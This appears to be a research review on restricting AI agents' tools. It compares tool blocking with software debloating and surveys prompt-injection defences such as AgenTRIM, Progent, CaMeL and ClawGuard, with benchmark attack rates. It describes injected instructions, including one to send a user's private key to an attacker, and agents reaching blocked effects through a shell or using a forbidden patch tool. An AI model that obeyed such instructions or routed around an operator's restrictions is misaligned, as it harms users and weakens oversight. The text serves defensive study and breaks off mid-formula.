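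Qian and colleagues tested these rules on the web browser Firefox. They recorded visits to 25 popular websites, debloated the browser and then tried 25 other sites. With no added code, the browser failed on 13 of them. With the second most generous rule, it loaded all 25, and the share of code removed fell from 68% to 60%. In further tests with other random selections, it failed on at most two sites. The rules make the program more reliable by keeping more code, which may include parts of features that the user did not want.

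### Disabling code while a program runs

Run-time debloaters disable code only in memory, each time the program runs. *Debloating Software through Piece-Wise Compilation and Loading* (Quach, Prakash and Yan, 2018) describes an early example, in which a compiler records which functions call which others. When the program starts, a modified loader uses this record to overwrite the library functions that the program doesn't need. The paper reports that this eliminated more than 79% of the code in a collection of standard command-line programs without affecting what the programs do.

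This work takes time every time a program starts. Agadakos and colleagues cite an average of 20 milliseconds for small programs that normally need less than two. Other run-time tools load only the functions that a program needs at that point in its execution. Brown and colleagues could not build the tool by Quach and colleagues and excluded two others that needed lengthy manual preparation, so there are no DIFFER results for run-time debloaters.

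Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Shelving it rather than Ditching it*, present 3DNDroid, a run-time debloater for Android apps. Android verifies a digital signature on each app, so anyone who edits an app must repackage it and sign it again. The researchers tried repackaging 200 of the most popular apps without otherwise changing them. Repackaging failed for 49, and another 31 would not install or start afterwards.

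3DNDroid modifies Android rather than the app. The user lists unwanted methods in a separate management app. Before passing a Java method to the interpreter, the modified Android runtime, the layer that executes an app's code, checks this list. If the method is on it, the runtime returns an empty result without running the method. If a listed method is already in machine code, the system fills the method's memory with zeros as it loads and adds an instruction that returns to the caller. The user can restore a method by taking it off the list and restarting the app.

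In the main test, an automated program sent random taps and swipes to 45 apps for about an hour each. The apps called only 162 of the 1,077 methods on their lists. 3DNDroid blocked all 162, but the other 915 went untested. In a separate test of machine-code methods, 3DNDroid disabled all 30 selected at random from six apps, but one app crashed because it needed a method on its list.

Android compiles frequently used methods into machine code, which then runs without going through the interpreter. So if a user adds a method to the list after Android has compiled it, the block does not take effect until the user clears the app's data or reinstalls the app.

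3DNDroid's check works because it runs in the runtime, which the app does not control. But it blocks methods by name, so another method in the same app could still produce the same effect unless the user blocks that one too. Blocking an agent's tools has the same limitation.

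## The argument from programs to agents

Early attacks that reused a program's own code called whole functions from the standard C library, libc. Defenders could hope to stop them by deleting the most useful functions, such as system, which passes a command to a shell. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) described an attack that chains gadgets together instead of calling functions, so "removing functions from libc is no help".

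An operator who blocks an agent's file-writing tool is like a defender who deletes the `system` function. Each takes away one named tool or function, but the agent or attacker may be able to get the same result without it.

### The steps of the argument

The terms used for programs correspond to terms for agents roughly as follows.

| In a program | In an agent |
|---|---|
| A feature that a debloater removes | A tool that an operator blocks |
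| A gadget still in the program | A tool still available |
| An exploit chain | A sequence of permitted calls |
| The number of gadgets removed | The number of tools removed |
| The expressivity of the remaining gadgets | The effects still reachable |

This mapping is an inference, but most of the premises around it come from published work. For programs, Brown and Pande argue that removing gadgets hinders an attack only if the attack needs them and no remaining gadget does the same job.

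Takashita describes an agent's reach as "the closure of what those tools do", meaning everything the agent's tools can do, alone or together. *AuthorityLens* argues that a control changes authority only if it changes which people or models can bring about an outcome. The remaining premise is that tools overlap. For example, a shell can read and write files, and so can dedicated file tools.

Blocking a tool therefore takes away an effect only if the remaining tools cannot produce it. This conclusion follows from the premises about agents alone and does not depend on the debloating research. The claim that operators who count blocked tools will often misjudge what they have achieved is a guess based on analogy with debloating. Debloating studies document a similar mistake and offer a better kind of measure, but only tests on agents can show how common the mistake is there.

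### When an effect is out of reach

Let T be the set of tools an agent has, and R(T) the set of effects that some sequence of calls to those tools can produce. An effect is out of reach if it is not in R(T). Blocking a tool t costs the agent the effects in

R(T) − R(T − {t})

and this set may be empty.

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro (2003) draw the same distinction for programs, between permission and authority. Permission covers what a program may do to things it can access directly, while authority also includes the effects it can cause through others. If Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies, then Bob has authority to read the file but not permission. An operator usually cares about an agent's authority, but a tool list records something like permission.

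Suppose an agent has four tools: read, write, mail and shell. The shell has the same file access as the other tools, and it also has a network connection and the login for the mail account.

| Effect | Ways to produce it |
|---|---|
| Learn what a file contains | read, or shell |
| Change a file | write, or shell |
| Send a message | mail, or shell |
| Send someone a file's contents | read followed by mail, or shell |
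| Start a program | shell |

Blocking write removes one of the agent's four tools but none of its effects, and the same is true of blocking read, write and mail together. Blocking only the shell removes one effect, starting a program. Once the shell is blocked, blocking mail removes two more effects, sending messages and passing on a file's contents. How many effects the agent loses when a tool is blocked therefore depends on which other tools are blocked.

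Without the shell, passing on a file's contents takes two tools, neither of which can do it alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) treats this case in general terms. It defines a set of capabilities A as contained if

cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

where cl(A) is everything reachable from A and F is the set of forbidden capabilities. The paper proves that two sets can each be contained while their union is not. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) applies the idea to skills, packages that users install to extend an agent. If one skill can read files and another can send data over the network, a policy against having both capabilities passes each skill separately but flags the pair. An operator who reviews tools one at a time would miss such combinations.

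Calculating what an agent can do is simple when it has a fixed list of tools with known effects. One starts with what each tool can do on its own, adds whatever those results make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. The calculation is harder when tool calls can change the rules about what is allowed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates this with the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" One must check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. The same checks apply to an agent that can edit its own permission settings.

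Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can answer such questions for every possible set of rules. Miller and Shapiro point out that people often misread this to mean the calculation is never possible, although researchers had shown that it is possible for at least three protection systems. Even without an exact answer, a cautious estimate can give either a reliable "no", which an operator needs to rule out an effect, or a "maybe".

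Takashita compared two ways of checking that the AI component of a trading application could not place orders. The existing test searched one source file for forbidden names. One of these, place_order, did not occur anywhere in the code, and the list omitted the functions that placed and sold orders. Takashita wrote a checker that follows calls from function to function to find what the component can reach, then planted eight violations. The checker caught all eight, and the name search caught two.

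In a second application, the checker at first found only three of the 11 functions that could reach a dangerous operation, because it overlooked one way of passing messages and one way of naming a library. A calculation of reach can therefore miss functions if its record of the possible routes is incomplete. Takashita also wrote both applications, so the results may not apply to other people's software.

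### Four predictions for agents

If the analogy is useful, the number of tools an operator removes should be a poor measure of how much reach an agent loses. The four-tool example shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. The prediction would be wrong if, across real agents, blocking each additional tool usually reduced the number of possible effects by about the same amount.

An agent that keeps a general-purpose tool, such as a shell, should also lose little when an operator blocks narrower tools, because the shell can produce many of the same effects. But an agent can lose its shell without losing much if its other tools cover the same effects.

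Changing an agent's tool set should sometimes extend its reach or remove a safeguard. Debloating adds gadgets because the compiler translates the shortened source code differently, but nothing comparable happens to a list of tools. A better precedent is an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988) recounts it in *The Confused Deputy*, with some details changed.

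The company's compiler could write debugging output to any file that a user named. Its developers later gave it permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. That directory also held the billing records. A user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy notes that the compiler's code for writing output was correct when its developers wrote it, and became wrong only when they gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own directory permission, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. An agent given a login for one task could make the same mistake on another. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies Hardy's analysis to agents, treating the tools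 an agent can see as standing authority. It argues that an agent should receive high-risk tools only when a task needs them and someone has authorised their use.

Blocking a tool can also remove a safeguard. A file-editing tool may refuse to change certain files, and if an operator blocks it, the agent may edit those files through a shell that has no such check. The debloated versions of rm similarly lost protections. For agents this is still an inference, which an experiment could test by counting harmful edits before and after blocking the tool.

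Finally, an agent should be unable to produce effects that need a credential it lacks, however many tools remain. If the shell in the four-tool example had neither the mail login nor a network connection, blocking mail would prevent the agent from sending messages or file contents. This is apparently why removing named tools eliminated half the kinds of effect in Takashita's inventory. The credential has to be missing from everything the agent can reach, including files it can read, not only from its settings.

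Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a separate capability for each file it was supposed to write. A capability here is a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics and one supplied by the user for the debugging output. A user who could not write to the billing file would have no capability to supply for it.

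### Where gadgets and tools differ

A leftover gadget is harmless until an attacker finds a bug that gives control of the program. An agent can use a leftover tool without any such bug, because choosing and ordering tool calls is its normal work. In this respect, leftover tools matter more than the debloating studies would predict.

Agents do have one advantage over programs, because a tool call passes through the harness, which can inspect or refuse it, whereas a gadget chain bypasses the checks that a program would normally make. The harness may not catch everything that a shell command does, however.

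Many gadgets are also accidents, whereas developers add tools deliberately. An operator can read the list of tools instead of scanning for hidden ones, and deleting one does not change the others. The high rates of new gadgets that Brown and Pande measured therefore can't be used to estimate how often blocking a tool will add reach. In an agent, unexpected reach is more likely to come from combinations of tools and from the many things a shell can do.

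The analogy is weakest for agents that can run code. Attackers build exploits from gadgets because modern operating systems stop them from running their own code. An agent with a code runner can write and run new programs, so it resembles a program without that defence. Counting the kinds of operation it can perform would be pointless, since it can carry out any computation from the start. Its limits come from the files, network connections and credentials it has.

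*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a related difficulty. Because the model itself "represents all possible programs at once", it is hard to decide in advance which privileges an agent needs. The paper adds that an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whether or not the current task requires it.

Tool sets can also grow during a session. Takashita's coding agent started with 43 visible tools and could load another 100 through a search. An operator who checked only the initial list would have missed those 100, although they added no new kinds of effect. Some agents can also pass work to other agents, so their reach includes whatever those agents can do.

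An attacker who builds a gadget chain is trying to cause harm, but an agent may simply stop when a tool is unavailable, without looking for another route. *When Safe Skills Collide* offers some evidence that the model matters more than the tools. In a control test, compliance was highest, at 17 of 18, with no skills installed. The paper concludes that skills provide a possible route to the forbidden calls, but the model's disposition determines whether it attempts them.

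An agent's reach therefore sets an upper limit on what it does, though it may usually do much less. An operator worried about occasional mistakes needs to know how often the agent produces an unwanted effect. The limit matters more to an operator worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, because those instructions may lead the agent to do things it would not otherwise do.

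### Older rules for confining programs

Security researchers studied these problems long before debloaters or agents existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program without letting it leak the customer's data to the program's owner. The program might save the data in a file, send it in a message, or encode it in the customer's bill, since the owner must receive a copy. It could also signal by varying how heavily it used the computer, which another program could detect as a change in performance.

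Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent these leaks, but Lampson considered this impractical. His looser rule, transitivity, requires any untrusted program that a confined program calls to be confined too. For an agent, limits on a shell must therefore extend to every process the shell starts. The trusted system underneath must also block every possible channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could find a rigorous way to identify them all. A list of blocked tools covers only the channels that someone thought of. Lampson's rules concern leaks and would not stop an agent from damaging files it is allowed to change.

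Saltzer and Schroeder recommend listing what a program may access instead of what it may not. If someone makes a mistake in a list of permissions, the system tends to refuse a legitimate request, and a user soon notices. A mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. A list of permitted tools is therefore safer than a list of blocked ones, but the advantage largely disappears if the list of permitted tools includes a shell.

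Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. A harness that checks file access through its editing tool but not through shell commands would violate it. Their principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job.

Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether "privilege" here means permission or authority, and the difference matters for agents. In the four-tool example, an agent with only the shell can produce all five effects, while an agent with read, write and mail can produce only four, even though it has more tools.

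*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that operators should apply least privilege to more than the list of tools an agent can see. They should also consider whether the current step needs a tool, which recipient or file a call names, how much data comes back and how much authority a helper agent receives. The paper also recommends measuring the share of attacks prevented, wrongly refused calls and the burden on users. Both kinds of failure, security problems and blocked legitimate use, had occurred at Tymshare, where each new permission for opening files created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that people legitimately used.

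## Experiments that change an agent's tools

Developers of coding agents disagree about which tools an agent needs. Some build special tools for searching and editing code, some provide only a shell, and others provide only a tool that runs code. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell compared all three on the same agents and tasks. They mainly wanted to know which was cheapest, but two of the arrangements remove the editing tools and leave a general-purpose one, so the results also indicate how much an agent loses when an operator blocks tools by name.

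### Coding agents without editing tools

Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.5. They tested each agent with three sets of tools: its default tools, a shell plus read-only file-browsing tools, and a single tool called execute_code, which runs Python and shell commands and keeps its state between calls. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

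The agents attempted 93 computation tasks, in areas such as data engineering and numerical calculation, and a hidden program graded the files they produced. They also attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Mini, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects such as Django and scikit-learn. For each bug, an agent must change the project's code to pass tests it has not seen. The researchers deleted each project's history, which might have revealed the real fix, and added the tests only after the agent had finished. They ran every task three times with each tool set.

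Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points between tool sets. The table compares the single code tool with the cheaper of the other two sets, which was the shell set for computation and the default set for bug fixes.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate (points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% (not significant) |
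| Bug fixes | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% (not significant) |
| Bug fixes | Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% |

Averages can hide tasks that an agent solves with only one tool set, so the researchers also compared results task by task. They counted a task as passed with a given tool set if at least two of the three runs succeeded. By this count, each agent got the same result with all three tool sets on 91 of the 100 bugs. Claude Code fixed 49 of those 91 with every tool set and the other 42 with none. The computation tasks are weaker evidence because most were too easy to reveal a difference. Claude Code solved 92 of the 93 with every tool set.

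Costs varied more, for reasons specific to each agent. With only the code tool, Claude Code had to write every edit as a script, and it produced 40% more output on the bug fixes. Much of its extra cost came from long, unsuccessful attempts. On the 49 bugs it fixed with every tool set, costs differed by only 4.1%. Codex saved money because it could combine several operations in one script and print less of the result. Blocking the editing tools but keeping the shell did not always save money, and for Codex's bug fixes it cost 4.8% more than the default tools.

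Whenever an agent fixed a bug without its editing tools, it changed files through a general-purpose tool. Agents fixed bugs this way about as often as they did with their full set of tools, as the analogy with debloating predicts for an agent that keeps its shell. Takashita's inventory supports the same prediction, but it lists only what the shell could do, whereas these agents used the shell to fix bugs.

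However, the task required these agents to change files, and the researchers had switched off their sandboxes and approval prompts. An agent that knew its operator had blocked the editing tools to prevent changes might have stopped or asked for permission. The experiment measures how well a shell replaces narrower tools, but not how often an agent would use the shell against its operator's wishes.

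Only an instruction in the prompt kept Codex from using its patch tool, which makes structured changes to files. The researchers audited one round of bug-fixing runs and found seven recorded uses of the patch tool with the shell set and four with the code tool, compared with 344 with the default tools. They give both rates as under 1%, presumably of all tool calls, since seven is about 2% of 344.

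The models in *Prompts Don't Protect* broke a similar instruction far more often, but their forbidden tool was the most relevant one for the task, while Codex had an easy substitute. The audit also counted only calls to the patch tool, so its count excludes the edits Codex kept making by other means. An agent can therefore obey an instruction about a tool almost always and still get the same result another way.

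### Two kinds of capability overlap

Yang and colleagues explain the similar pass rates by "capability overlap", a term that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Are Tools All We Need?* In that paper, the term means the overlap between what a tool adds and what the model can already do by reasoning in text.

Zhang and colleagues gave models arithmetic word problems padded with related but useless sentences, which the models solved either by reasoning in text or by using a calculator. In a third version, the calculator returned only a placeholder, to separate the calculator's benefit from the difficulty of calling it. GPT-4.1-mini solved 91% of the problems by reasoning in text, 49% with the placeholder and 77% with the working calculator. The calculator helped, but not enough to offset the errors that came with the tool-calling format.

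Let B be the set of problems that a model solves with the working tool but not with the placeholder. The overlap is the share of these that it also solves with no tool:

overlap = |{x ∈ B : the model solves x by reasoning alone}| / |B|

For GPT-4.1-mini, B contained 780 cases, and the model solved 744 of them (95%) without the calculator. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, the overlap was only 56%.

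Yang and colleagues use the term for overlap between tools. They point out that ordinary shell commands can do the same work as Claude Code's tools for reading, searching and writing files. The exception is its edit tool, which replaces an exact piece of text in one step and is awkward to imitate in a shell.

An operator who blocks a tool should consider both kinds of overlap, because a model that can do the job by reasoning doesn't need a tool. For example, a model without a calculator can still add up a column of numbers, and changing its tool list won't prevent that.

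Yang and colleagues report in *SWE-agent* (2024) that a set of commands designed for language models raised the success rate on SWE-bench by 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell. A later agent, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and only a shell, but it solved more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of tasks that people had checked. The two results come from different models and different sets of tasks, but they suggest that newer models depend less on special tools. If so, blocking narrow tools restricts a current model less than it would have restricted one from 2024.

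### Checking names and checking paths

A developer can also look for reachable effects before running anything, as Takashita did for the trading application. The path checker caught all eight planted holes, while the list of forbidden names caught only the two in which a listed string appeared word for word in the searched file.

The list missed a call to the order function under an unlisted name and another call through an intermediate helper. It also missed a direct write to the file that records the application's simulated trading account. Even a complete list of buying functions would not have caught this write, because it used none of them, although it could have the same effect on the account as a purchase.

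Takashita's checker had a similar problem with names at first. It relies on a hand-written map of what each part of the application may do. In the first version, the AI components were not allowed to change settings, and any call to the function that writes settings files counted as a change. Four of the five AI entry points failed the check because they used the same function to record their own activity. Takashita then had to distinguish calls to the function by the file they wrote to.

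The finished map must list every such destination, and the checker will not run if the code contains one that the map lacks. Writing the map also exposed a false claim in the documentation that the AI never bought anything without approval. One component made purchases without approval on the simulated account.

The same person wrote the application and the checker and planted the holes, so the result of eight out of eight can't be used to estimate how many unknown holes the checker would find. The checker also could not trace about 70% of the calls in the application's Python code. Takashita says nearly all of these are calls to harmless built-in functions, and relies on the planted holes to justify confidence in the rest.

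This method works only if a program's calls already exist in its source code. An agent with a shell composes its commands as it works, so a similar checker could record only that the shell can reach whatever its files, network connection and credentials allow. Takashita could be more precise for ordinary code. The map allows the desktop part of the application to start one named program, and the check fails if the code starts any other.

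### Changing the tool list at each step

Other researchers have tested whether restricting an agent's tools protects it against prompt injection. Many use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated agents handle email, bank accounts, Slack messages and travel bookings. In one attack, a file contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. Researchers measure how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task. AgentDojo's agents have only narrow tools and no shell.

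*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that sits between the model and its tools. It labels tools that only read information as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. If the agent proposes only low-risk tools, it keeps all of them for that step. If it proposes only high-risk tools, it gets those and no others. If it proposes a mixture, it must wait until a later step to use the high-risk ones. A second language model then approves or rejects each high-risk call, based on a short summary of the task's progress.

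Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM with GPT-4o on the most effective of five attack types. Attack success fell from 24.3% to 2.3%. Task success rose from 71.1% to 77.1% without an attack and from 60.4% to 69.2% under attack. The shorter tool lists were probably not the main reason for these gains, because task success dropped when the researchers removed the component that summarises progress. AgenTRIM also made the agent take 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much.

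AgentDojo includes a simpler defence, a filter that uses the user's request to choose a shorter list of tools. In the same tests, it reduced attack success to 4.6%, but task success without an attack fell to 62.8%. A list chosen at the start can leave out a tool that the agent turns out to need later.

Most of the attacks that still worked against AgenTRIM used a mislabelled tool. The attacker asked the agent to visit a certain website, and AgenTRIM allowed it because fetching a page counts as reading. This instruction appeared in all 21 Slack tasks and succeeded about half the time. On the other 606 attacked tasks, only three to five attacks succeeded in each run. Visiting a website changes nothing on the user's side, but the site's owner can see the visit, and the address can carry data. Betser and colleagues suggest that organisations handling confidential information label such tools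 as high-risk, but labelling every tool high-risk substantially reduces task success.

If the agent had a shell, AgenTRIM would depend more on its second model, which reviews each call. The default rule would label the shell high-risk because it can change files, but once a task needed the shell, the filter would have to provide it with all its capabilities. Only the second model could then stop a hidden instruction from taking effect, and it would have to work out what the command does.

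One experiment by Betser and colleagues contains an exception to their assumption that a smaller tool list never increases risk. They wrote three policies, each requiring the agent to call a safety tool whenever it used a certain other tool. An ordinary agent always complied when it had the safety tools and broke the policies every time when it did not. This result is partly true by definition, because an agent cannot call a tool it does not have, but it is a measured case in which removing tools also removes a safeguard. When the safety tools were missing, AgenTRIM avoided violations by not using the tools that required them.

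### A shorter list that barely affected attacks

Restricting tools by type of task worked much less well in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026). The paper presents AgentWarden, a system built for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that offers at least 15 tools in every session. AgentWarden predicts the type of task from the user's first message and allows only the tools that this type needs. When the task is to summarise a document, this removes 73% of the tools. A separate filter inspects each call before it runs.

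Sidik and Rokach measure success partly by the share of available tools that the agent uses, which rose from about 5% to 56% in OpenClaw sessions. In a test of 500 tasks, AgentWarden also blocked all 70 attempts to use the shell. But on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%, and the task success rate without an attack fell from 90.7% to 89.7%.

Sidik and Rokach attribute AgentWarden's result on AgentDojo to the fact that the attacks arrive in the results that tools return, while AgentWarden controls the calls. That cannot be the whole explanation, because AgenTRIM also controls calls and stopped most attacks on the same benchmark. A more likely explanation is that AgentDojo lacks the tools AgentWarden blocks most strictly, such as the shell, and that the attacks used tools the agent also needed for ordinary work. For example, if an agent needs an email tool to do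 its user's work, an attacker can get it to send emails with the same tool.

AgentWarden's measure of tool use has the same weakness as a gadget count. It improves whenever an unused tool disappears, whether or not an attacker would have needed it. The comparison is imperfect because the large improvement in tool use and the small change in attack success come from different tests.

### Rules about what a call contains

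If the agent needs a tool that an attacker could also use, a defence has to distinguish between calls to that tool. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with rules about a tool's name and the values passed to it. For example, a rule may allow Slack messages to the user but not to anyone else. Progent checks every call before it runs and blocks any that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have altered. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. A program that checks logical formulas then compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

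A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A proposed rule change that would allow any new call needs approval. Even if a hidden instruction manipulates the model that writes the rules, the set of permitted calls cannot grow without that approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The first set of rules alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. In these main tests, the researchers simulated a careless user who approved every expansion, so the protection came from the rules that the language model wrote, not from monotonic confinement. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, which suggests that asking a person to review them would not burden them much.

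Shi and colleagues report that Progent preserved task success. Betser and colleagues report a clear loss, but they took some of their figures from a paper about a different defence and call the comparison approximate.

Progent's guarantee covers calls, so its value depends on how closely a call determines what happens. A rule that fixes the recipient of a message limits who receives it. A shell command is a single piece of text that can start any program, so a rule about that text has the weakness that Anthropic describes in its rules for shell commands. If a policy allows the shell to run a script, the script's contents and effects can change while the set of permitted calls stays the same. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the more general criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people easily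 get wrong when they write them by hand.

CaMeL, also from 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material but cannot call tools. A custom interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. If an attacker's text has changed a recipient's address, the interpreter can block the message because the address came from an untrusted source.

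Published accounts disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. Betser and colleagues describe its task success as very low, though their figures for CaMeL are also second-hand. The accounts agree more about speed. Betser and colleagues estimate that CaMeL and another defence, AgentArmor, take three to nine times as long as an undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL was also significantly slower in testing than defences that only filter text or adjust prompts.

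CaMeL suits tools with clear inputs and outputs. Its interpreter could record which data went into a shell command and mark the result as untrusted, but it could not follow that data through the files and processes the command touched, so it would have to block many useful commands or trust the shell more than the data justified. Planning ahead is also hard for a coding agent, which often chooses its next command after reading an error message.

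### A defence that covers shell commands

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a newer defence, *ClawGuard*, on OpenClaw agents that do have a shell. Before the agent uses any tool, its model proposes rules for the task covering tools, shell commands, file paths and network addresses. The user can change these rules, but a fixed set, such as one against reading stored login keys, takes priority. ClawGuard then allows or blocks each call, or asks the user if no rule settles it or if a command appears to disguise what it does.

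In the paper's example, a user wants a summary of some blog posts, and one post contains an instruction to send the user's private key to an attacker. ClawGuard blocks the resulting command both because the task's rules do not allow the shell and because the fixed rules protect the key file. The file protection matters more in a task that needs the shell, but it inspects commands rather than making the file unreadable. A command that reached the key without recognisably naming its location might get through, unless ClawGuard flagged it as suspicious and asked the user. An operating-system limit on access to the file would apply however the command was worded.

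Zhao and colleagues recreated AgentDojo's attacks in OpenClaw and tested them on five models. Even without a defence, the attack success rate was zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most 3.1% for the other three. With ClawGuard, it was zero for all five.

Attacks hidden in skills or in the descriptions of outside tools were more effective, because agents normally treat that material as guidance. On SkillInject, a benchmark of malicious skills, average attack success across the five models fell from 34.3% to 8.3%. On MCPTox, which tests malicious tool descriptions, it fell from 37.9% to 10.5%. GPT-5.4's remaining failures on SkillInject mostly involved no suspicious tool call. For example, a malicious skill included an instruction to give certain websites a high score in a review. Restricting tools cannot prevent this, because the harm is in the text the agent was supposed to write.

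### Security and usefulness

The table collects the results that include a figure for attack success. The ClawGuard rows are averages over five models.

| Defence | Attacks | Model | Attack success | Task success without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTRIM | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 24.3% to 2.3% | 71.1% to 77.1% |
| AgentDojo's tool filter | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 24.3% to 4.6% | 71.1% to 62.8% |
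| Progent | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% to 1.0% | Reported as preserved |
| AgentWarden | AgentDojo | DeepSeek-chat | 90.3% to 88.9% | 90.7% to 89.7% |
| ClawGuard | AgentDojo, recreated in OpenClaw | Five models | 1.4% to 0% | 87.4% of the original, on other benchmarks |
| ClawGuard | SkillInject | Five models | 34.3% to 8.3% | As above |

The defences cannot be ranked from these figures, because attack success rates differed so much between the undefended agents. Two teams using GPT-4o on AgentDojo measured undefended rates of 24.3% and 39.9%. The rates for DeepSeek models are even further apart, at 90.3% for Sidik and Rokach and 3.1% for Zhao and colleagues, who used a different harness. Slack was the most vulnerable of the four AgentDojo settings in Betser and colleagues' baseline but the least vulnerable in Sidik and Rokach's, so AgentWarden's absolute figures need particular caution.

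ClawGuard's tests show most clearly how an agent's usefulness depends on the user. Zhao and colleagues measured task success on three benchmarks of ordinary work. When they rejected every action that needed approval, the agents kept 87.4% of their original task success on average. When they allowed up to three approvals per task, the agents kept 95.1%. Under the stricter setting, the agents lost the most on web browsing, where they kept 78.5%, because browsing involves many sites that the rules did not anticipate. They kept 94.9% on fixing software bugs.

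Every action that needed approval was also rejected in the attack tests, so the low attack rates and the 87.4% figure describe the same setup. When the user can approve actions, an agent completes more of its work, but its security also depends on whether the user notices a malicious request.

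## Tool inventories, documentation and incidents from deployed agents

The agents in AgentDojo have only narrow tools, and Yang and colleagues switched off their coding agents' sandboxes and approval prompts. A deployed agent may have more than a hundred tools, access to real accounts and a set of permission rules. Evidence about deployed agents is less controlled, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them.

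### One coding agent's tools

Takashita asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool its harness offered in one session. The agent listed 143 tools, of which 43 were available at the start and the rest could be loaded later through a search. It then used the tools' descriptions to sort them into ten classes of effect.

For each class of effect, Takashita removed every tool with that effect from the list, except the shell, and checked whether the effect was still reachable. Takashita worked this out from the list alone, and the agent did not try to produce any of the effects. In the table, one tool can count towards several effects.

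| Effect | Tools at the start | Tools loaded later | Still reachable through the shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a file in the sandbox | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Start a process | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Reach the network | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| Change the code repository | 1 | 7 | Yes |
| Read secrets in the environment | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Change an outside service | 12 | 28 | No |
| Publish to a public place | 1 | 9 | No |
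| Contact a person | 7 | 4 | No |
| Start another agent | 6 | 0 | No |
| Act at a future time | 4 | 1 | No |

Takashita had expected the 100 later tools to add effects, but the initial 43 already covered all ten classes.

Five effects remained possible after the named tools were removed, but one of them, reading secrets, is a trivial case. The shell was the only tool on the list that could read secrets, so there was no other tool to remove. Of the nine effects that tools other than the shell could produce, four remained possible. Removing only the shell would have eliminated one effect, reading secrets.

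According to Takashita, the other five effects became unreachable because the shell had no credentials for them, such as a login for sending messages. This fits the prediction that a missing credential limits an agent more reliably than a shorter tool list. The result for publishing is less certain because the shell could reach the network and some websites accept material without a login.

The ten classes also leave out ordinary reading. The table's counts add up to 98, so at least 45 of the 143 tools have none of the ten effects, apparently because they only look things up. An operator worried about an agent reading private documents would need an inventory that included these tools.

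Takashita also found that six of the ten classes of effect, produced by 66 tools, could outlast a reset of the agent's working memory. Examples include a change to the repository, a message or a scheduled task. Removing the six tools labelled as network tools would eliminate none of these effects. Takashita concludes that cutting off the network would not help, but the calculation removed only those six tools. Disconnecting the machine might well stop the agent from sending messages or publishing, depending on where the harness runs the tools that do this.

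The inventory covers one session of one product, and the agent classified its own tools. The agent may be able to do less than the table suggests, because the inventory doesn't account for the product's permission checks on individual calls, or more, if the tool descriptions are incomplete.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

Many agents get tools from programs called MCP servers, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) points out that MCP standardises how an agent calls a tool but leaves most security enforcement to each server. A server that checks every tool separately can still allow something unsafe when one tool uses a file or setting that another has produced.

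The model chooses among these tools by reading their descriptions, and it cannot see the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often the two disagree. Let Φ stand for what a tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, each as claimed in the description or as actually coded. A tool is inconsistent if

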